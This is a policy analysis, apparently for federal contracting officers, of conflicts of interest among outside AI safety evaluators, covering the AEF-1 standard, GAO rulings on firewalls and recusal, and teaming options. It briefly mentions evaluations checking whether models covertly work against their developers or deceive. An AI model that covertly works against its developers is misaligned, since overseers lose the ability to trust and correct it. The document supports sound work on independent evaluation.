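| METR at Anthropic | Six staff use internal tools and publish risk assessments | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months checking whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
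| METR at OpenAI | Staff look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | The first phase covers that one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | OpenAI approves the staff, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers analyze the internal workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

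These arrangements show that outside organizations can do demanding work quickly once they have access. Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment worried people in the field about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

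The same assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much the host controls. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

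OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

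OpenAI had earlier set out four areas and seven principles for safety assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Giving a developer time to repair a security hole is sensible, but an agency that relied on these evaluators' published reports would get results on the developer's schedule, about questions the developer had helped choose.

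An embedded evaluator also becomes harder for an agency to hire because its staff are busy and have seen confidential material. The officer would have to ask what the staff may tell the government about that material and whether having seen it gives the evaluator an advantage over other bidders.

The White House is about to increase this demand. In September 2026, companies voluntarily pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators under its Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

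Six rich companies hiring evaluators in the same month could leave a federal agency with far fewer unconflicted ones to choose from. An evaluator with no developer clients in November might have one by January. Over time, the new money could pay for more staff and attract new firms, but many of those firms would start out with a developer as their main client. A market count from last autumn may already be wrong, so the officer should date the count and repeat it shortly before award.

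### AEF-1 and the case against it

An agency that wants to sort evaluators by independence could start with AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on December 4, 2025, as a set of minimum conditions with a checklist. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 prohibits the company whose system is being tested from having organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and it requires the evaluator to disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Transluce, METR and SecureBio are early adopters.

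The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in its September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. It said that frontier developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment may depend on the findings. It also called for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unwelcome result.

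These conditions are useful but looser than an OCI review. They allow flat evaluation fees of any size. Firm A could meet all three conditions while depending on Developer X for 30% of its revenue, if all its income from X came from flat testing fees. Firm C would fail the condition against other commercial business because it resells X's model. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic also looks hard to reconcile with that condition.

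Bak-Coleman criticized AEF-1 on December 3, after people involved in the project had responded to the earlier post by pointing to the standard. The main complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is that the checklist covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. It has no question about a job that ended last month, past consulting or a pending job offer. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

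In one case Bak-Coleman cites, an evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. In another, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. That report's checklist omits his recent employment at OpenAI.

The job talks are the more serious example, because the developer could reward that person directly. But Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for them, so METR evidently told readers about the talks even though the checklist didn't ask. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could also cover a job offer. Disclosure of an offer may therefore depend on the evaluator's honesty, because an evaluator can answer every checklist question truthfully and still leave the offer out.

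Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't bar a competitor from doing so. The example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI after taking investment from Anthropic. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work on that basis. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but the gap still matters because it would allow Firm B's kind of bias. Heart-disease guideline panels in the US are stricter. A member with a relevant tie to a competing drug's maker can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

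Other complaints concern family and friends, donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the hope of future access. That hope is probably the hardest to fix through disclosure, because every evaluator that wants to work with a developer again has it.

The Forum does not appear to have answered the second post by December 5. It had already conceded in its September letter that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluators effective. A contracting officer can easily turn Bak-Coleman's criticisms into extra questions for bidders about jobs and consulting in the past four years, current job talks, competitors' shareholdings and major donors. The officer should not treat an AEF-1 checklist as clearance. An agency considering AEF-1 as a condition of bidding should remember that likely bidders wrote it. Although the Forum did not write it under a government contract, the concern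 is much the same as with biased ground rules.

### Shortages that the agency creates

Some scarcity is real. If a developer gives only one team access to its unreleased model, and no agency has the power or bargaining position to change that, only that team can evaluate it. More often, the agency's own terms determine how many organizations can respond.

Contract size is the easiest factor to change. An agency that asks for five kinds of testing in one award will get bids mainly from organizations that do all five, which tend to be large firms and firms that have long worked for developers. A specialist in biology or cybersecurity may not bid.

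Short deadlines also limit which firms can compete. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, and both teams are experienced. A newcomer that still has to build simulated networks and write its tests would need longer. An agency that wants a report in six weeks has largely limited its choice to firms that already have these in place, probably from earlier work for a developer.

The thin-market argument is weakest on access to the model. If the agency expects each bidder to bring its own access, only the developer's partners will qualify. The agency could instead negotiate access itself, through CAISI's agreements or as a condition of buying the model, and pass it on to whichever evaluator it hires. Skilled evaluators would then depend less on a relationship with the developer to qualify. But if the developer could review and approve the evaluator's staff, as OpenAI can with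 Transluce, it could keep out the people it fears most. Limiting the developer's veto to security problems would reduce that risk.

Staying independent is expensive for evaluators, so it matters how much a federal contract pays. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for evaluators unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund. Such a fund would make an evaluator less dependent on any one developer, but the money would still come from the industry. A federal contract brings in outside money, and if it covers salaries, computing power and some of the cost of building tests, the evaluator has less need for developers' fees or credits. A contract that covers only the hours spent on one report leaves the evaluator to find the rest elsewhere.

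An officer can check for all this by issuing two requests for information. The first describes the work on the agency's current terms. The second divides the work into separate areas, allows a few more months, and promises access and computing power. The second should go to research centers and their sponsors as well as to companies. If it draws responses from more organizations that can do the work, the agency's original terms caused part of the shortage. The agency may still have a good reason for those terms, such as a model that will be released next month, but it should then cite urgency rather than claim that no other evaluator exists.

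Organizations may exaggerate in their answers. Firm F, which is new, has an incentive to say it can do the work, and Firm A has an incentive to say no other firm can. The agency can ask for a sample test on a public model, which requires no special access. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A sample test would give the agency some evidence of a firm's expertise and of whether its tests can be repeated.

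Repeated exceptions could also keep unconflicted evaluators scarce. An evaluator that turns down developers' money gives up a lot of income, as Firm A's earnings from Developer X suggest. If agencies hire firms like A whenever those firms ask for an exception, Firm F will have given up that income for nothing. Its investors or donors will notice, and the next founder will take developers' money.

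There is little evidence yet on how strong this effect is in AI, because the market is so young. Exceptions might even help, because people who learn the work at a developer or a conflicted evaluator can leave and start something new, as former OpenAI staff did when they founded AVERI, an institute that develops standards for AI audits. But experience takes years to build, and a new organization needs customers who value its independence. Agencies are among the few likely customers of this kind. An exception for a single urgent evaluation probably does little damage, but five in a row for the same firm and the same reason suggest that the agency has stopped looking for alternatives.

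### Counting evaluators for the $12 million contract

The count for Developer X's model looks very different when the officer does it by test area.

| Test area | Value | No conflict found | Able but conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | $7.2 million | Center E | A, B, C and D |
| 4 | $2.4 million | Firm F | A, B, C and D |
| 5 | $2.4 million | None | A, B, C and D |

The agency would seem to need a remedy for the full $12 million if it insists on one contractor for everything. If it divides the work, Center E and Firm F can cover four of the five areas, worth $9.6 million, even after it excludes every organization with a conflict. The shortage is then limited to the fifth area, worth $2.4 million, or 20% of the work.

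Dividing the work means the agency must manage more than one agreement, arrange access for each team and make sure that the results fit together. Even if this added 10% to the price of the first four areas, the extra cost would be $960,000, or 8% of the original budget. That seems reasonable for keeping severe conflicts out of most of the evaluation, though an agency with a fixed budget would have to test less or find the extra money.

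Relying on only one unconflicted organization per area is also risky. Firm F is small, and if two of its engineers leave, area 4 may have no unconflicted evaluator. Center E would have to evaluate three areas at once. The officer should check whether each organization has enough people for the required dates and whether CAISI could take over if one does not.

The agency needs to look more closely at Area 5 before accepting that the shortage there is real. Center E might be able to learn the work in four months, or a foreign institute might already have tested something similar. If neither is true, the shortage is real, and the agency must consider either hiring A, B, C or D for that area or postponing it.

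The 20% figure measures money, not danger. If area 5 tests whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, it may matter more than the other four areas combined, and a biased result there could cause most of the harm the agency was trying to avoid.

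## Firewalls and recusal inside a conflicted firm

If the fifth test area has no unconflicted evaluator, Firm A will probably bid for it and offer to manage its conflict internally. This is the cheapest remedy for the firm because it keeps both the developer and the agency as customers. Conflicted firms usually offer both a firewall, which separates the staff who work for the agency from those who work for the developer, and recusal, a promise to withdraw from tasks in which the firm has a conflicting interest.

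### What a firewall consists of

In their 2025 draft, DoD, GSA, and NASA define a firewall as "a barrier against the unauthorized flow of information" and list several elements it may include. The table shows what these elements could mean at Firm A and adds an audit.

| Part | What Firm A would do |
|---|---|
| Separate staff | The engineers who test the model for the agency do no work for Developer X and have a different manager. |
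| Separate premises | They work in a locked office that the rest of the firm cannot enter. |
| Separate systems | They keep their files on their own network, which logs every access. |
| Non-disclosure agreements | Each engineer, and the firm itself, promises in writing not to pass on what the team learns. |
| Separate pay | The engineers' bonuses do not depend on how much X spends with the firm. |
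| Audit | Someone outside the team checks the logs and reports any breach to the contracting officer. |

The draft provides for some checking, though its definition does not include audits. A bidder that relied on an existing firewall would have to state that, to its knowledge, nobody had breached it while the firm prepared its bid, or explain the breach. The government could also review whether a contractor was following its mitigation plan.

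Nearly every part of the firewall controls information. Separate pay is the main exception, but it changes only what individual engineers stand to gain and leaves the company's interest in X unchanged.

A firewall can work well against unequal access to information, because that conflict does harm only if the information reaches someone who can use it. If Firm A's engineers learn the agency's plans but never pass them to the people who write the firm's next bid, the firm has no unfair advantage. In GAO's *Johnson Controls World Services, Inc.* (2001), the winner's subcontractor had information that other bidders lacked, and there were no meaningful procedures to separate the employees who had it from those preparing the proposal. GAO sustained the protest.

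A firewall has to be in place before the information it protects is shared. If it is set up too late or someone breaches it, DoD, GSA, and NASA would have the contracting officer consider other methods, such as giving the same information to every bidder.

### Why a firewall does not cure impaired objectivity

An evaluator can favor a client without receiving any information from the rest of the firm. The engineers behind Firm A's firewall would still know that X is their employer's largest customer.

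GAO accepted this reasoning at least as early as *ICF Incorporated* (1991). The Environmental Protection Agency wanted a contractor to help manage Superfund, its program for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Part of the job was to recommend ways to spend less on the companies that did the cleanup. Two of ICF's sister companies were among them, though ICF itself was not. ICF offered to train its staff, remove some directors, rearrange its offices and loosen its ties to its parent and sisters.

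The contracting officer concluded that these steps mostly limited communication, and that ICF "need not communicate" with its sister companies to advance their interests. ICF could leave out a recommendation that would cost them money. GAO found it reasonable to exclude ICF.

Lawyers often quote GAO as saying that firewalls are "virtually irrelevant" to impaired objectivity. The phrase comes from GAO's *Aetna Government Health Plans, Inc.; Foundation Health Federal Services, Inc.* (1995), which cites *ICF* for the point, although the phrase does not appear in *ICF*. GAO was writing about a "Chinese wall", an older term for a firewall, and accepted in the same sentence that such a wall may resolve a conflict over access to information.

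The *Aetna* dispute was over a contract worth more than $2.5 billion to manage health care for military families and retirees in California and Hawaii. A consulting firm, Lewin-VHI, did much of the evaluation of the bidders' costs. One bidder, QualMed, planned to give Lewin-VHI's sister company a subcontract worth about $183 million. The two affiliates agreed that their staff would not communicate about the competition, and the evaluators' pay was not explicitly linked to the result. QualMed and a rival were nearly tied, and QualMed won largely because of Lewin-VHI's judgment.

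GAO accepted that the firewall may have prevented leaks and pressure on the evaluators, and it had no evidence that the evaluators were biased. It still sustained the protests because the organization and its affiliates had a conflict, regardless of what the individual evaluators stood to gain. Once hard facts establish a significant conflict, GAO presumes harm unless the agency has avoided or mitigated it.

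GAO also criticized the agency for relying on a plan prepared by the affiliates' lawyer. The plan did not give the value of the subcontract or disclose that the two companies shared three of their four directors. An officer who receives a firewall plan from an AI evaluator should therefore check the firm's account of its conflict before evaluating the firewall itself.

GAO repeated the phrase, this time about a "firewall", in *Nortel Government Solutions, Inc* (2008). SRA, a contractor, designed changes to the Drug Enforcement Administration's main computer system. It then won a second contract to run the agency's technology, which included commenting on those designs. SRA offered to manage the contracts through separate organizations if the agency thought this necessary. A competitor argued that SRA might "subconsciously pull its punches" when reviewing its own work. GAO sustained the protest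 because staff on both contracts would still have an incentive to benefit SRA.

GAO's *Cognosante, LLC* (2012) adds an argument that is important for AI evaluation. Cognosante was in line to audit Medicaid claims for the federal government in 11 states, including North Dakota, and already had a contract to audit claims for North Dakota itself. The state paid it a share of the overpayments it found, while the federal government would reimburse its costs and pay a performance-based fee. Cognosante could therefore earn more by auditing the most promising claims for the state, which would reduce the federal government's recovery.

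Cognosante argued that only collusion between its two teams could cause harm, and that a firewall would prevent it. GAO agreed that a firewall might make it harder to game the system. But the company would still decide where to put its resources, and GAO found that the contracting officer had reasonably rejected the firewall. An AI evaluator's managers could likewise give X their best engineers and the agency their newest ones. The agency's team might then miss a dangerous ability even if every member was honest and nobody broke the firewall.

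*Aetna* and *Nortel* are better authority than *ICF* and *Cognosante* for telling a contracting officer not to rely on a firewall alone. In *Aetna* and *Nortel*, the agencies had accepted the firms' plans and GAO overruled them. In *ICF* and *Cognosante*, the agency had rejected the barriers, and GAO only had to decide whether that was reasonable. It might also have deferred to a well-explained decision to accept them.

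"Virtually irrelevant" seems too strong as a description of how people behave, though. An engineer is freer to report bad news if the manager of X's account cannot call to complain. A firewall can reduce that pressure, but the company would still lose just as much if X took offense.

### Two Air Force programs and one adviser

Firms often offer a firewall and recusal together. GAO considered both in *Leidos, Inc.* (2019), which concerned two Air Force technology programs in the same division.

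The first program, Enterprise Information Technology as a Service, tested commercial providers of networks, user support, computing and storage at a small number of the Air Force's roughly 200 bases. The results would shape the Air Force's overall technology strategy. The second program, the Common Computing Environment, moved Air Force software to commercial cloud services and had already transferred more than 30 applications.

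A company that GAO calls Subcontractor A advised the Air Force on the experiment, including on how to move software to the cloud. It had also worked for Leidos on the cloud program since 2016, and Leidos proposed to use it again in the Air Force's 2019 competition for the next cloud contract.

The Air Force worried that Subcontractor A could use its advisory role to send more work to the cloud program, where the contract paid for some work by the hour. Subcontractor A would also have an interest in the Air Force extending that contract. An early version of the company's mitigation plan acknowledged that the two programs might overlap, but a version from October 2018 left this out.

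In May 2019 the contracting officer told Subcontractor A that its latest draft dealt with access to information but not with impaired objectivity. The company's final plan in June again relied mainly on a firewall. The advisory team was a separate unit whose members signed strict non-disclosure agreements and could not help with bids where their inside knowledge might be useful. Only a senior vice president and a marketing team supported both programs, and neither had access to the protected information. If the Air Force asked for advice affecting the cloud contract, Subcontractor A would recuse itself. Leidos added that the main advisory contractor could then use another subcontractor.

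The officer rejected both measures in September and removed Leidos from the competition. The firewall left people on both programs working for the same company, with the same reason to want it to do well. The recusal offer had several faults:

- Subcontractor A was a key adviser, and the Air Force needed it in every part of the experiment.
- As a subcontractor, it could not withdraw from the advisory work on its own authority.
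- It was unclear who would do the work in its place.
- The cloud program was too central to the strategy for the company to advise on one while ignoring the other.

Leidos replied that Subcontractor A had never needed to recuse itself and that the programs would stay separate for the foreseeable future. GAO said these arguments "miss the point" because they addressed how likely a conflict was, not whether recusal would resolve it. Leidos also complained that it had repeatedly asked the Air Force for comments on the plan. GAO held that writing an adequate plan was the bidder's job and denied the protest. Because it decided the case on impaired objectivity, GAO did not rule on access to information.

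*Impaired Objectivity and the Ability to Influence* (2020), by the law firm Perkins Coie, advises contractors to confirm that they have the authority to recuse themselves before offering to do so, and to name who would take over. An AI evaluator would have trouble naming a replacement, because in a market with few firms the obvious choice is often another firm with a conflict.

### A firewall that nobody could show existed

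GAO's *Steel Point Solutions, LLC* (2021) involved a more basic problem, which was that Deloitte could recommend that an agency spend money on products Deloitte sold. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had hired Deloitte to recommend and install software that would automate office work. Deloitte bid about $16.2 million, and Steel Point, the protester, bid $29.6 million. Deloitte was also a subcontractor on another order, under which it helped the agency decide which technology to invest in. GAO called this a "textbook example" of a firm able to influence its own fortunes.

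The contracting officer noted that the main contractor on the second order had promised a firewall if Deloitte faced a conflict, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had put one in place. The officer also asked only whether Deloitte would evaluate its own work, and overlooked its advice on purchases.

GAO counted the missing firewall against the agency, which is a little odd if firewalls are virtually irrelevant. It may have done so because a different company would have run this firewall and could have kept Deloitte away from the conflicted advice.

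Under a third contract, Deloitte was helping to review the security of the agency's systems, potentially including the software it was about to install. The officer relied on a promise of recusal from Deloitte's 2018 proposal, but nothing showed that the promise had become part of the contract. In the same proposal, Deloitte had promised not to pursue the kind of work it had now won. Its new proposal contained only the sample mitigation plan that the agency had sent to all bidders.

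The agency pointed out that the security contract was about to end, but the two contracts would overlap for a time, and Deloitte might also win the next security contract. GAO sustained the protest. The agency later waived the conflict, and GAO denied a challenge to the waiver, according to *Offeror Doesn’t Need to Neutralize an OCI* from PubKGroup, a federal contracting news service.

An officer can avoid the agency's mistake by putting the mitigation plan into the contract and asking for proof before testing starts. For a firewall, the proof could be a staff list, a record of who can open the files, and the signed agreements. For recusal, it could be a list of the excluded tasks and the name of whoever will do them.

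### Where GAO has accepted barriers

In *Leidos*, GAO acknowledged that a firewall had cured impaired objectivity in some earlier cases, citing a 2007 decision, *Business Consulting Associates*. In those cases, a separate entity took over the conflicted work, and the firewall kept the conflicted firm from influencing it. A guest in Federal News Network's *Why bidders for federal contracts need to deal with conflicts of interest* similarly said that impaired objectivity usually cannot be mitigated unless it is confined to a subcontractor that can be walled off.

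A firm may also have no conflict to mitigate if its work for a client is unrelated to the evaluation. In GAO's *B-241652* (1991), a company could monitor safety at nuclear power plants even though it consulted for some of them, because the consulting would not affect its advice.

This decision could help some AI evaluators with developer clients, but it does not help Firm A much, because Firm A does the same kind of testing for X, on earlier models from the same developer. A firm that only managed X's payroll would have a better argument, although it would still not want to lose a customer that provided 30% of its revenue.

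It is hard to find clear cases of GAO accepting a barrier between affiliates as a cure for impaired objectivity. GAO wrote in *Aetna* that there was no basis for distinguishing a firm from its affiliates when the concern is biased judgment. As a partial exception in that case, the same health agency had approved a similar barrier between Lewin and another sister company in 1992, two years before the disputed plan. That company expected to earn less than $3 million from supplying software to one of the bidders, about 0.06% of the bidder's total price.

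GAO later described that stake as trivial compared with the $183 million subcontract, but did not rule on whether the 1992 barrier was good enough. The agency had first told Lewin that only stopping the merger that created the conflict would be enough. It changed its mind within weeks, and GAO thought the agency's need for Lewin's help was a significant reason. An agency that depends on one AI evaluator could face the same pressure to approve a weak plan.

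The size of an affiliate's stake therefore seems to matter more than the quality of the barrier. Splitting Firm A into two companies with the same owner would change little, because the owner would still lose $12 million a year if X left.

### What the 2025 draft would allow

The unfinished rule is slightly more favorable to firewalls than GAO has been. DoD, GSA, and NASA say that when impaired objectivity may pose a significant risk to performance, officers "should not" accept a firewall as the only mitigation and should consider adding other methods. Their examples of significant risk include a contractor with large financial ties to the industry it advises on, which describes Firm A well. A firewall could therefore be part of the mitigation, which fits the evidence better than calling it irrelevant.

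Under the draft, a firewall meant to limit information sharing may not be enough when an affiliate has the conflicting interest. Officers can also require controls on who takes part in the work, to block the affiliate's influence. For instance, if Firm A's parent company had a second business that depended on X, the plan could keep that business's executives from choosing Firm A's testers, setting their budget or editing their report. This would partly address the problem in *Cognosante*, but executives who run the whole company would still have an interest in both businesses.

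One passage in the draft lets officers use barriers so that a contractor's affiliate can compete for a related contract later, if the barriers would benefit the government, for example through "increased competition in a narrow industry field". Frontier AI evaluation is a narrow field, but the passage does not make a firewall sufficient for an evaluator judging its own client just because few firms can do the work.

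Suppose an agency hires an evaluator whose sister company sells software for monitoring AI models, and the agency expects to buy such software next year. The agency would usually bar the sister company from that competition. If only two companies make suitable software, the agency might prefer to set up barriers now so that the sister company can bid. The officer for the later purchase would then decide whether the barriers had worked. The draft describes these measures as "resource intensive" and allows them only for affiliates.

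### When recusal works

Unlike a firewall, recusal takes the decision away from the conflicted organization. It works best when the conflict affects a few tasks that the agency can identify in advance and give to someone else.

Recusal is simplest when only one person has a conflict. PubKGroup reports a protest over a federal building manager who had a second job and would have evaluated the winning contractor. The manager signed letters withdrawing from all matters involving that contractor, directly or indirectly, and GAO accepted this. Because the conflict was the manager's own, the office could still do its work after the manager withdrew.

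Recusal could also work for a firm that evaluates many AI models. Suppose an agency pays a firm to test one model from each of ten developers every year, and one developer is the firm's client. The firm could withdraw from testing that client's model, and another evaluator could take over that tenth of the work. But if the agency compares the ten models, the firm could still help its client by being harsh on the other nine. It could also choose tests for all the evaluators to use that suit the client's model. The recusal would need to cover choosing the tests too, or the agency would have to choose them itself.

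*Aetna* shows how a partial recusal can fail. Another consultant, not Lewin-VHI, scored the most subjective part of the bidders' plans for mental health care, which was the part most relevant to Lewin-VHI's sister company. But Lewin-VHI's staff then joined meetings, in their own offices, where they acted as "devil's advocates" and challenged those scores, including the sister company's. Some scores changed as a result. A recused AI evaluator should therefore stay away from review meetings and drafts as well as the test itself.

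Before choosing a winner, the agency also has to consider how recusal would affect the work. GAO sustained a protest by Science Applications International over an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) contract because the EPA had not done this. The EPA accepted that the winner's involvement in regulated activities could create a conflict on certain tasks, but did not consider how that might affect the winner's performance. A bidder that would have to withdraw from a third of an evaluation is offering less than its proposal suggests, and the agency may have to pay someone else to do that part.

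Recusal makes no sense when the conflicted tasks are the ones the agency is buying. In *Nortel*, the chair of the agency's technical panel testified that it would be "negligent" not to get the operations contractor's view of new designs. If SRA had recused itself from reviewing its own designs, the agency would have lost advice it considered essential.

### Applying both remedies to Firm A

Suppose Firm A bids only for area 5, at $2.4 million. X pays the firm $12 million a year, five times as much. Assume that $1.8 million of the bid covers the four judgments graded earlier (choosing the tests, drawing out the model's abilities, scoring unclear answers and wording the finding). The other $600,000 covers running the computers and keeping records.

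| Arrangement | What improves | What risk remains | Overall conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | Nothing | Firm A has a strong reason to please X in all four judgments | Severe |
| Firewall | The agency's plans are less likely to reach X, and X's account managers have less chance to press the engineers | The firm could still lose $12 million a year, and its managers still decide who does the testing | Severe |
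| Firewall, and recusal from wording the finding | Firm A cannot soften the conclusion | Weak tests or too few attempts could already have hidden the danger | Serious to severe |
| Recusal from all four judgments | Firm A has little room to favor X | Nobody without a conflict is available for $1.8 million of the work | Low for the work that remains |

The firewall would be worth having because it protects the agency's confidential information, but it does not lower the grade and could make the evaluation worse. Firm A is attractive because its engineers have spent two years testing X's models. If those engineers stay on X's side of the firewall, the agency has to rely on their colleagues, who know less about the model. If they move to the agency's side, the evaluation is done by people who know X's staff personally and may hope to return to that work.

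Recusing Firm A from a single judgment helps only a little, because each judgment depends on the ones before it. If another organization wrote the conclusion, but Firm A had stopped after three attempts at an attack when thirty were needed, that organization would have no successful attack to report. Recusing Firm A from drawing out the model's abilities would remove more of the risk, but that is the skill the agency most needs from the firm.

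Full recusal removes most of the bias, but it also removes most of the evaluation. Firms B, C and D could do the missing $1.8 million of work, though each has its own conflict. In areas 1 to 4, the agency could give the judgments to Center E or Firm F, but then it would have little reason to hire Firm A there.

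## Moving the evaluation, selling the conflicting business or barring future work

A firewall does not change Firm A's reason to please Developer X, and recusal means the agency must find someone else to do the work. A stronger remedy has to change who makes the judgments or what the conflicted firm stands to gain. The agency can have an unconflicted subcontractor do the sensitive tasks, ask the firm to give up the interest that causes the conflict, or bar it from certain work for a time. The 2025 draft from DoD, GSA, and NASA would let an officer exclude a bidder for impaired objectivity only after explaining in writing why less restrictive remedies would not protect the government.

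### Giving the conflicted tasks to a subcontractor

Suppose Firm A wins the whole $12 million contract and gives the testing in area 4 to Firm F. Firm F has no ties to X, but the conflict could remain because F now works for A. In an ordinary subcontract, the agency has no contract with the subcontractor. The main contractor, or "prime", chooses the subcontractor, sets its budget, reviews its drafts and pays it. Firm A could use any of these powers to get a result that suits X.

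DoD, GSA, and NASA write that giving the work to an unconflicted team member "will not reduce the risk" by itself. The agency also needs controls to ensure that the conflicted company has "no input or influence" on how the team member does the work. The draft does not list these controls, but for an AI evaluation they could look like this:

| What Firm A could do | Control |
|---|---|
| Pick a weak or compliant subcontractor | The agency approves the subcontractor, and A cannot replace it without the agency's consent. |
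| Allow too little time or computing power | The prime contract fixes the budget and schedule for the area. |
| Ask for changes to a draft | F sends its drafts and final report straight to the agency. |
| Delay or dispute F's invoices | A must pay F within a set number of days after the agency accepts the work, whatever F found. |
| Hint that more work depends on the result | A and F disclose all their other business, and A may not offer F new work for an agreed period. |

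Firm A's control over Firm F's future work is the hardest problem to deal with. F is small, and A may be its best source of subcontracts. A ban on new business between them would protect F's judgment, but F would lose income it may badly need. The agency could reduce the financial pressure on F by buying more of its work directly.

The agency should insist on the wording of the subcontract as well as the prime contract. The draft would exempt commercial subcontracts from the clause that enforces the mitigation plan, so F might have only the duties that A wrote into their agreement.

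### A conflicted prime and a conflicted subcontractor

GAO has accepted a plan for a conflicted prime contractor to use unconflicted subcontractors, though only on the agency's second attempt. The Defense Information Systems Agency needed engineers to investigate radio interference, assess equipment and advise on radio spectrum policy. It chose ITT, which made military radios, radar and jamming equipment. ITT might therefore have had to judge its own products or those of its competitors and customers, so it proposed giving such tasks to subcontractors behind a firewall.

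GAO's *Alion Science & Technology Corporation* (January 2006) rejected the agency's estimate that at most 15% of the work would create a conflict, because the agency had never properly examined what ITT sold or who bought it. The agency also saw no possible conflict in investigating interference, although ITT's own plan acknowledged that one would exist if an ITT product was involved.

The agency then redid its analysis. It listed ITT's products, competitors and customers, went through every project from the previous fiscal year, and marked the ones that would have given ITT a conflict. These made up 32% of the spending, more than twice the original estimate. The agency also identified subcontractors that could do each kind of conflicted task, and concluded that using them would have little effect on cost, timing or quality. In September, GAO found this analysis reasonable and denied the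 protest in its second *Alion Science & Technology Corporation* decision (2006).

Alion, the losing bidder, objected that the agency could not trust ITT to report its own conflicts. GAO replied that the agency was required to check each task order itself and would do so. The agency also planned to issue separate orders for the conflicted tasks.

*Alion* is only a partial guide for AI evaluation. ITT had no conflict in about two-thirds of the work, which gave the agency a good reason to want it as prime contractor. Firm A, however, has a conflict in all five areas because each concerns X's model. GAO also did not discuss whether ITT's subcontractors might soften their advice in the hope of more work from ITT. The 2025 draft's test of "no input or influence" looks stricter than the one applied in *Alion*.

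An agency can also mishandle a conflict when only a subcontractor has it, though that arrangement sounds safer than a conflicted prime. In GAO's *A Square Group, LLC* (2024), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) wanted a contractor to independently check enrollment and payment data from the HealthCare.gov insurance marketplace, which CMS runs. It chose Cogent People at $30.6 million over A Square Group at $37.3 million. One of Cogent's subcontractors already helped run the marketplace and produced the data, so it might be checking its own work.

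Cogent promised that the subcontractor's staff would not check payment data, and the contracting officer concluded that this dealt with the whole conflict. But the promise did not mention enrollment data, and Cogent had put one of the subcontractor's employees in charge of checking that. CMS argued that people often use the two terms interchangeably. GAO disagreed, because CMS's work statement and Cogent's bid both treated checking payment data and checking enrollment data as separate tasks.

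Cogent's staffing plan also contradicted its promise, because it assigned four of the subcontractor's employees to the payment checks for several hundred hours each in every contract period. Cogent revised its bid three more times after making the promise but never changed these assignments. Nothing in the record showed that CMS had considered how Cogent would do the work without those employees. The contracting officer suggested using some of the subcontractor's roughly 13,000 employees who did not work on the marketplace, but GAO replied that the conflict applied to the whole company.

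GAO sustained the protest and told CMS to reassess the conflict. Crowell & Moring's *Agency Said Awardee Fully Mitigated OCI; GAO Says* (2024), a law firm alert, calls this a rarer kind of loss. Agencies usually lose OCI protests because they failed to analyze the conflict, but CMS had analyzed it and documented its conclusion.

A plan for an AI evaluation could fail in the same way if it barred a conflicted subcontractor from scoring the model's answers but still let that firm choose the tests. The officer can catch this by crossing the conflicted firm's people off each task in the staffing plan and seeing who is left to do the work.

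The officer should do this early. Under the draft, talks about a mitigation plan would not normally count as formal discussions with bidders. But if a change to the plan altered the bidder's technical approach or price, the officer would have to hold formal discussions or drop the bidder. Moving a whole test area to another organization would almost certainly alter one or the other.

### Two possible teams for Developer X's model

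Firm A could lead the $12 million evaluation with Center E and Firm F as subcontractors, or Center E could lead it with Firm F and Nonprofit D as subcontractors. Either team can cover all five areas.

| | Firm A leads | Center E leads |
|---|---|---|
| Areas 1 to 3 ($7.2 million) | Center E | Center E |
| Area 4 ($2.4 million) | Firm F | Firm F |
| Area 5 ($2.4 million) | Firm A | Nonprofit D |
| Sets budgets and assembles the report | Firm A | Center E |
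| Work that a conflicted organization could influence without controls | $12 million | $2.4 million |
| Conflict in area 5 | Severe | Moderate to serious |

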